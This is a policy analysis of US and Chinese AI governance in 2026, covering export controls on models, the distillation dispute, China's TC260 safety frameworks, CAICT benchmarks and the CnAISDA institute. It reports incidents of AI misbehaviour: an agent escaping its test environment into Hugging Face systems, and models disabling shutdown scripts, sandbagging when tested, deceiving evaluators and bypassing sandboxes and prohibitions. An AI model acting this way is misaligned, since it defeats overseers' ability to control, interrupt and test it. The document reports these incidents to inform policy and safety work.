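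The reasons for the order are disputed. Hoefer explains that the order came in a letter that neither side has published. The government acted after another company reported a jailbreak of Mythos that alarmed officials. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same things. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. Later reporting suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

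Hoefer distinguishes two grounds on which a government could restrict a model. The first is that the model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. The second is that the model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the first. The second leads to many more restrictions, but Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

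The order lasted less than four weeks. On 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser referred to the reversal of the Fable 5 ban. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, confirmed on 9 July that the controls on Anthropic's models had been lifted. The speed of the reversal suggests that officials came to see the danger as smaller, thought Anthropic had dealt with it, or found the ban's drawbacks too great.

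One drawback of the order appeared the next day, when the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence, but Z.ai could not have built the model overnight, so the order can explain at most the release date and the advertising. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

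James Lewis of CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, considers the ban irrelevant and the danger exaggerated. He argues that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities close to America's, and that China recently announced two or three programs with effects like those of Mythos. But he also cites estimates that Mythos can do in hours what takes other flaw-finding tools weeks, which would matter a great deal to a hospital that needs a month to install a patch.

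In his September article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also treated hacking by models such as Mythos as a risk, separate from the risk of foreign technology controls.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires only access to the stronger model, not stolen files, so a company that wants to prevent distillation has to watch for suspicious customers or shut some of them out.

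In April 2026 the US House committee on China published a report called *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company were also coordinating against distillation that month. On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world. According to a Reuters report quoted in the introduction to an essay by Xiao, the department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with foreign governments. DeepSeek was among those accused.

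Xiao Qian published that essay the day before the cable, so she was replying to the House report and the companies. She describes distillation as a widely used way to make smaller models nearly as good as larger ones at lower cost. She writes that its legal status is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. She cites the argument that distilled models could serve cyberattacks, disinformation or military purposes as an example of Washington treating AI competition as a security matter.

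In her view, this turns companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic into "gatekeepers" who decide which countries get advanced AI and on what terms. She expects developing countries to suffer most, because they must either accept the gatekeepers' rules or spend years building their own systems. She concludes that governments need to prevent security arguments from becoming "tools of exclusion".

The dispute escalated in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Americans debated whether Chinese developers had reached the frontier by copying. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". According to Semafor, Beijing also vowed to retaliate.

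In that essay, published on 3 September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their talks on AI. Five days later, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). The advisory imposed no sanctions.

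In July, Chinese officials defended distillation to the Americans as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but this does not answer the narrower complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several.

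The safety argument against distillation would be strongest if distillation spread dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. In July, RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to partners, Z.ai had little chance to train on its answers, unless the single-source report of Chinese access to the model is true. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, but its success suggests that a Chinese developer can reach this level of hacking ability without copying the most dangerous American model.

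Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Citing this and American security reviews of Chinese models, she warns of a cycle of escalation. She also gives an example of what both sides lose by shutting each other out. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

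### China's October 2026 export controls

By July, Beijing was considering controls on its own models. RANE, citing Reuters, reported that officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, both open and closed. They also considered making the theft or leaking of model technology an offence under the National Security Law and limiting the funding of AI start-ups. FDD attributed the discussions to concern about hacking and likened them to the American order a month earlier. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that the plans would also cover foreign takeovers of advanced start-ups, a measure that has more to do with keeping technology in Chinese hands than with preventing hacking.

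That month, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published by Stanford, wrote that it was unclear whether the discussions came from worry about AI alignment or about know-how leaving the country.

On 16 October, China's Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to the Commerce Ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026). But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, including those already under way, and state the recipient, country, purpose and expected value.

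The table combines the ministry's explanation, reprinted by JRJ, with details of the AI list from Chan (2026), an Associated Press report titled *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

| Technology or way of sending it abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned |
| Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data | Banned |
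| AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure | Banned |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities | Restricted |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on a company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation of a restricted model abroad | Restricted |
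| Foreign use through an API (a connection for other software), app, website or online service | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |

The limit of 2 trillion parameters, or weights, is based on a model's size. Chan notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed it. Foreigners can keep copies of any such model that its developer has already released openly, and the developer can still sell access to it. A new open release would need a licence, but the ministry promises that companies will usually be able to export as soon as they file.

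In the title of its 29 October newsletter, Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight". The exemption for published technology, the automatic licence and the ministry's stated aim of encouraging open-source cooperation all support that reading. Beijing also has commercial reasons to keep models open. Tech Policy Press points out that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users and train new models at the same time, and that open models ease this because users can run them on their own hardware.

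Even when a licence is automatic, the ministry learns who is about to release what, and a later rule could make the licence harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is letting models keep flowing while making clear that it could stop them.

#### How Beijing justifies the controls

The ministry gives safety and national security as its reasons for controlling AI. It warns that AI-driven malware could attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that "non-state actors" who obtained it could harm China and humanity. It also wants to keep AI under human control, the phrase Xi Jinping used in July. In the same statement, the ministry offers to work with other countries against loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

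The ministry uses looser wording when it explains the whole draft, saying it wants to prevent *shikong* (loss of control) and the improper spread of technology. Here the term covers solar cells and gene therapy as well as AI, so it can hardly mean a machine escaping its operators and more likely means technology ending up in the wrong hands.

The ministry says that the revision targets no country, and does not present the AI controls as a way to compete with the United States. Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that updating the catalogue helps keep core technologies from leaving the country, now that China exports technology as well as importing it. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the listed tools as ones Beijing considers vital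 to competition with Washington.

The ministry also defends the draft by noting that all major economies have export controls. A month later it accused Washington of stretching national security too far with the remote-access rule. It could reconcile these positions by arguing that its own list is narrow, since it says most Chinese AI technology will remain free to export. But it has accepted the principle that a government may keep advanced AI from foreigners for security reasons, so its dispute with Washington is about how far such controls should go.

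### Cyber risk or exclusion?

Both governments may have seen models become dangerous hacking tools and tried to guard them, or they may have used the language of safety to keep valuable technology from competitors. Decisions that hurt the decision-maker's own interests are good evidence for the first explanation, because a company or government that only wanted an advantage would have avoided them.

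The June order took away an American company's two best products, cut off allies as well as rivals, and gave Z.ai a selling point. It would have been a very poor way to help American business. Fear that China might distil Mythos could still have played a part, but the order's breadth suggests that it was more a response to alarm about a jailbreak.

Moonshot also made a concession when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, saying it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes the company's aim of avoiding open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The draft controls had come out eight days earlier, so Moonshot may have wanted to please the ministry. Even if so, it expected the ministry to worry about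 hacking ability.

The distillation dispute fits the second reading better. The American companies are protecting their products from competitors, and the public argument has mostly been about whether Chinese developers caught up unfairly. A safety concern would apply equally to an American start-up that distilled a dangerous model and released it without safeguards. Xiao's charge of exclusion is therefore more convincing here than it would be against the June order, which came after her April essay.

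China's draft reflects both motives in different provisions. The ban on malware technology and the limits on tools for finding flaws respond to the same danger as the June order. Much of the rest is hard to explain as a response to danger. The draft leaves online access alone and licenses open releases automatically, which would be strange if the ministry mainly feared that foreigners would misuse large Chinese models. But registration is required when a company sells or licenses listed technology abroad, or when a Chinese technology owner comes under foreign control. Those rules protect know-how and ownership while the finished models spread.

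Two other provisions suggest the same. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This could be a safety rule, since there is little use in withholding technology that is already widely available, but a country protecting its lead would do the same. The ministry also promises easier exports for some joint work among members of WAICO, the AI organisation China launched in July. Membership does not show how safely a country would use the technology, though it may matter to China's influence.

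A speaker from the consultancy Trivium China said in a podcast that Beijing was balancing the competitiveness of its models, the cyber risks they pose and its ability to control them. This account fits the draft better than either reading alone. It also means an American negotiator could find common ground with Beijing on malware without expecting it to treat the rest of its list as a safety matter.

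Neither government has published what test result would lead it to restrict a model. Hoefer notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models before release, and has examined some with their safeguards removed, but that no public standard connects its findings to export controls. China's 2-trillion limit is public, but it is based on size, and a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. If both countries used the same test of hacking ability and announced the score at which they would act, each could check whether the other had restricted a model because it was dangerous.

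## China's own safety standards: the TC260 frameworks from 2024 to 2026

China's main official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued in a new version every September since 2024. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua, the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. The framework is voluntary guidance, while China's binding rules deal mostly with what AI systems tell the public. Foreign readers who know only one of the two will get a lopsided picture of Chinese AI safety.

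### Three classes of risk

TC260 divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, or when an AI system goes wrong while carrying out a task. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possible loss of human control over AI.

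The inherent class covers familiar faults such as made-up answers, biased algorithms and poisoned training data. It also covers models that seize system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. It doesn't name the models, but the last case resembles the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable.

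TC260 criticises closed models because the company behind each one designs its safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. It also criticises open models, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, so TC260 would probably have left out the criticism of open models if it had only wanted to flatter Chinese companies.

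The application class includes AI agents, cyberattacks and "embodied" AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. One of TC260's concerns is that a single faulty machine in a warehouse or drone fleet could make the others fail.

Loss of control appears in all three classes. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that launches an attack on its own is an application risk, and AI that has escaped human control altogether is a derivative risk. The cases TC260 says have already happened fall outside the derivative class.

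### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Version | Classes of risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent and application | Nobody can rule out that future AI will acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Derivative risks added | AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence first; new principle on preventing loss of control |
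| 3.0, September 2026 | Same three, with agents and embodied AI treated separately | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend; the principle now stresses runaway agents |

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It urges vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. The Chinese verb (已显现出) means the trend is already visible, but in the English summary printed with Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), AI only "may show" it.

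Versions 1.0 and 2.0 described a future machine that might seek power, whereas this passage describes something TC260 believes has begun. But in the preface, TC260 gives no measure of the trend and does not ask anyone to stop. A company like Xiaomi, whose head of AI models expects self-evolving AI soon, could agree with the whole preface and continue its work.

The principle on preventing loss of control (可信应用、防范失控) dates from version 2.0. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said it guards against threats to human survival, including a possible "AI breaking loose". In version 3.0, the principle's main example is runaway behaviour by agents. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control, as Xi Jinping had asked in July.

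In a separate principle, on combining tolerance with caution, TC260 calls for timely action against risks to human survival, national security and the public's rights. It also wants research into common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. However, it introduces all five principles by calling innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务).

### Grading risks and managing agents

Appendix 1 covers risk grading. Under the framework's principle on risk, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and the response should match the grade. The same language model could therefore get a low grade in a video game and a high one in an intensive care unit.

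This suits products better than research, because a system that improves its own successors inside a laboratory may have very few users, and its scale of use is then a poor measure of the danger described in the preface. The follow-up work also concentrates on products. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) covers a draft national standard released in July for grading the security risks of AI applications.

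Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, takes up nine of the 48 Chinese pages, three times as many as the appendix on grading. 虎嗅网's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that 3.0 follows agents from design and deployment through instructions, planning, tool use, memory and output to shutdown. The main text sorts the risks into four kinds:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
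- Planning: the agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker replaces its goal.
- Tools: a plug-in or service that the agent relies on feeds it false data.
- Memory: an attacker plants false information that the agent later treats as its own knowledge.

Much of this list comes from ordinary computer security, where limiting access and checking outside software are standard practice. These practices are harder to apply to agents because people instruct them in everyday language. At a Shanghai forum in September, Wei Tao, the chief technical security officer of Ant Group, cited research in which agents could bypass about 80% of their prohibitions. Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026) also quotes his warning that even a 2% rate of bad decisions becomes serious over a long task. If each decision has an independent 2% chance of error, an agent will make 50 decisions without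 a mistake only about 36% of the time.

TC260 had prepared for the appendix with a 90-page report on agents in the spring. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report identified 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. But the report proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

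### One risk in two frameworks

Suppose a hospital asks a software agent to recover a missing file, and the agent, without being told to attack anything, breaks into a supplier's server to get it.

TC260 would class this as an application risk, under threats to cybersecurity. Its entry on autonomous attacks describes an agent that pursues a legitimate goal, oversteps the rules and forms the intention to attack by itself. If a criminal had ordered the break-in, it would fall under the spread of attack capabilities, which covers people who launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language. As evidence for autonomous attacks, TC260 cites tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks and broke through the limits of the test environment. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a sandbox, or sealed-off test environment,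 at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

The agent would probably get a high grade for setting, because it works in a hospital, and for intelligence, because it plans and acts alone. Its grade for scale would depend on how many hospitals use it.

TC260 attributes autonomous attacks to weak limits on the model's behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring. Isolation may be the most important of these to strengthen. Ren Kui, a professor at the Shanghai forum, said that AI can go from finding a flaw to completing an attack in as little as 27 seconds, which leaves a human supervisor little time to respond to an alarm. A separate TC260 guide from September 2025 covers how to grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to AI Safety in China.

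TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. In this case the developer would have to deal with the model's tendency to break rules, the provider with the agent's permissions, and the hospital with how its staff use it. Each could blame the others, and 虎嗅网 considers responsibility the least developed part of China's system for agents. Chen Liang, a law dean who spoke at the forum, suggested assigning responsibility to whoever controlled the agent's behaviour, could have prevented the harm and profited from the agent.

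The closest European text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers the most capable models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for a hypothetical company, based on that chapter and on elements common to developers' existing policies. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

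Under the code, the hospital break-in would come closest to loss of control, because people could not reliably direct the model. If a criminal had ordered the attack, it would be cyber offence. The developer sets risk tiers based mainly on what its model can do, adds safeguards, and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

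| | Framework 3.0 | EU code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Application risk: autonomous cyberattack | Loss of control, or cyber offence if a person ordered the attack | Mostly |
| Grade | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Developer's tiers, based mainly on model capability | Partly |
| Countermeasure | Limits on behaviour, isolation, monitoring, emergency response | Similar safeguards, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Mostly |
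| Responsible party | Developer, service provider and user | Model developer | Partly |
| Banned content | Illegal output counts as a risk | Not one of the four named risks | No |
| Legal force | Guidance | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Partly |

The two texts largely agree on what the danger is and how to reduce it. They differ most on the hospital. In China, the hospital affects the grade and has its own duties, while the EU code deals with the company that made the model. China and the EU could still use the same test of hacking ability. The score would help determine the model's EU tier, and in China it could count towards the assessment of the system's intelligence, which is separate from the assessments of setting and scale.

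Any agreement based on these texts would have to allow for frequent revisions. American developers revise their frameworks about as often as TC260 does. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which added areas of risk, in the same month that Framework 2.0 came out. A common test would be easier to maintain than matching documents.

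### How the guidance becomes standards

Although the frameworks are not binding, they can show which rules are coming. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he adds that companies can win users' trust by following the framework.

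In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 published a practice guide for businesses that use agents in July, and by September a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications (智能体应用安全基本要求) was in preparation, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Most TC260 standards are voluntary, so this would be a considerable step up.

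WG9, TC260's AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, is now responsible for much of this work. TC260 previously handled most AI safety standards in a group that also covered quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou suggested mutual recognition and also called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

Four days later, TC260 published a more ordinary set of priorities. AI Safety in China lists six: grading application risks, assessing companies' security capabilities, human-like AI services, agents, safety guardrails, and data protection. None specifically concerns biological weapons or models that deceive their testers, though the work on agents and guardrails could address some of these risks. TC260's existing standards plan, from January 2025, was designed to put Framework 1.0 into practice, so a new version would give a better idea of how seriously it takes frontier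 AI risks.

Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Concordia AI, which specialises in frontier risk, has joined the group.

News of a wider plan came in November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, describes standards for the whole life of AI systems and planned legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The reports gave no timetable. In April, two state media articles had argued against a comprehensive AI law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

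### The binding rules on content

Developers face stricter demands on their models' output, because registration with the CAC depends on meeting its standards. The main one is the generative AI security standard of November 2025. The China Media Project explains that the standard's 2,000 or more test questions must cover every kind of content a service generates, in every language it supports. The standard also calls for developers to filter training data and label it using uniform methods.

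The standard's first heading, "core socialist values", covers "undermining national unity and social stability", "promoting terrorism and extremism" and "endangering national security". A body that played a key part in drafting the standard interprets these categories very broadly in a set of sample questions, though they could be read narrowly. It treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. Negative foreign opinion of China can count as a risk to national security.

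Besides asking about Taiwan, Alex Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, but also included government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. Developers therefore still have some room to differ in how their models answer, at least in English.

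Other binding rules are closer to Western concerns. A regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, bans virtual partners for minors and requires providers to intervene when a user is at high risk, for example of suicide. Measures issued in April require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a second expert review. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement this year, driven by the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries.

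Binding rules on frontier risks are much less extensive. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming (testing that tries to provoke dangerous behaviour) and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government.

#### Can frontier risks be handled separately?

Colville argues that key aspects of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Beyond objecting to censorship, he cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian regimes' use of AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, the content standard adds to the danger that safety rules are supposed to reduce. Colville is therefore wary of claims that the two sides now want the same thing, such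 as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's remark that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

One reply is that governments can deal with frontier risks separately. Someone can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen without asking it about Taiwan, and a foreign government can accept the result without endorsing anything else. This fits with Colville's view that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, though he worries that they will overlook the rest.

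The reply works well for individual tests. It works less well for certificates, which could combine both kinds of result, or for institutions, where some of the same people work on both. For example, two scientists who contributed to the content standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

The two kinds of safety could even conflict. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, 6% of its reasoning, the text it writes out before answering, involved sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". If developers train models to keep forbidden subjects out of their reasoning, that reasoning may become a less accurate record of how a model reached its answer. Testers who look for deception would then lose some of their evidence.

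### CAICT's tests

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark is one of China's most prominent state-backed sets of tests. The think tank launched it in 2024 to cover harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. In 2025, the published results were limited to made-up answers and the security of coding models.

Of the 15 coding models that CAICT rated in July 2025, nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Rating 11 of the 15 as medium risk or worse was surprisingly critical for a state body assessing leading Chinese companies. The ratings cover only coding safety and do not show how the models would do on deception or biological weapons.

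CAICT's November 2025 report also describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to manipulate it. Another finding in the report is a flaw that Peking University researchers discovered in DeepSeek's R1. When they gave it the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree", it could not stop reasoning. Strings of random characters could have the same effect. Someone could use such a flaw to waste a company's computing power, but it has little to do with AI seeking control.

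In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which covers much more of what worries frontier safety researchers. AI Safety in China calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. It adds three areas:

- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
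- agents and the platforms they run on.

Content and frontier safety have separate headings, so a foreign regulator could in principle use the frontier results and ignore the others. But the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new areas. ChinAI highlighted tests of coding models, smartphones and development platforms. Companies had to register, and CAICT planned to test in June and July and then issue certificates.

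The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. That would make sense if developers had worked hardest on the content tests they must pass before launch. Foreign agents may have the same weakness, so finding out whether Chinese rules are the cause would require comparing Chinese and foreign agents on the same tasks.

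Another benchmark may be on the way. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led effort to address concerns such as data leaks and made-up answers. CAICT acknowledged in January that AI is harder to test than conventional network and data security, and that defences are still exploratory.

CAICT publishes most of its results anonymously, which is an obstacle to Zhou's idea of mutual recognition. A foreign regulator would need the models' names, and would probably also want to see the questions and rerun some of them. CAICT has a reason to withhold names, since companies volunteer for its tests and might stop if a bad score became public. But it could share the names with foreign regulators in confidence. Foreign testers can also evaluate open-weight models without Chinese permission.

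## China's safety institute and what its AI developers do

The obvious contact for a foreign regulator who wanted to see CAICT's unpublished results is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its member organisations and the companies that build the models do the testing, rather than CnAISDA itself.

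### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then set out to create an equivalent. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea. The next month, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. It did not specify which risks the system should cover.

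Several groups wanted to serve as China's national AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a similar national network. He also became the head of a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

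CnAISDA's design made it unnecessary to choose between these groups. Its founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and CCID, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. They suggest it may handle coordination, or represent economic development among members more concerned with safety.

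A network also suited the government's priorities because it gave China a voice in international discussions without creating an agency that might impose new tests on Chinese companies, at a time when leaders wanted AI to drive economic growth. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in those discussions. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so the structure alone does not show a lack of commitment.

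CnAISDA's founding document focuses more on extreme risks than the French and Indian announcements did. Its English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version proposes early warning (预警) about such systems without mentioning thresholds. The difference is important because a warning without a threshold sets no limit for developers to break and leaves open what anyone must do next.

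### What CnAISDA can do, and what it has done

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025, the same researchers repeated their finding about CnAISDA in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* and noted that it still had no website in Chinese, so it was probably not trying to instruct Chinese companies.

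Singer and colleagues had guessed that CnAISDA's backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the Commission, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had confirmed the government's support before. Huo did not say whether that support included money or authority.

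Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CnAISDA's most technically capable member, seems to lack legal power over companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also builds its own models, which gives its staff the engineering experience to examine other companies' systems closely but means they would be judging competitors.

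CnAISDA has been most active as a host. In July 2025 it organised the first main session at WAIC devoted explicitly to AI safety. In March 2026 its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign non-profit (Institute for AI International Governance, *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG*, 2026).

The safety institute's most relevant event for shared standards was a closed-door meeting on 18 July 2026 about testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that trust depends on open methods and tests that others can reproduce. Participants also discussed mutual recognition, but the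 Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports no joint test or timetable.

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that China's planned international AI organisation, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety. But so far WAICO has concentrated on helping developing countries use AI, while CnAISDA still describes itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes.

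American policy makes that role harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not ban conversation, but AI Frontiers expects its unclear limits to discourage technical work. Other governments are freer to work with BAAI, and Singapore has already done so on red-teaming.

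### What the companies promised

The companies that signed the December 2024 pledge made six commitments, covering safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published the pledge. The alliance is a consortium that works under the industry ministry's guidance and is closely tied to CAICT.

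It resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks with concrete thresholds that would trigger action. Zhipu signed then, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined in February 2025. By October 2025 none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

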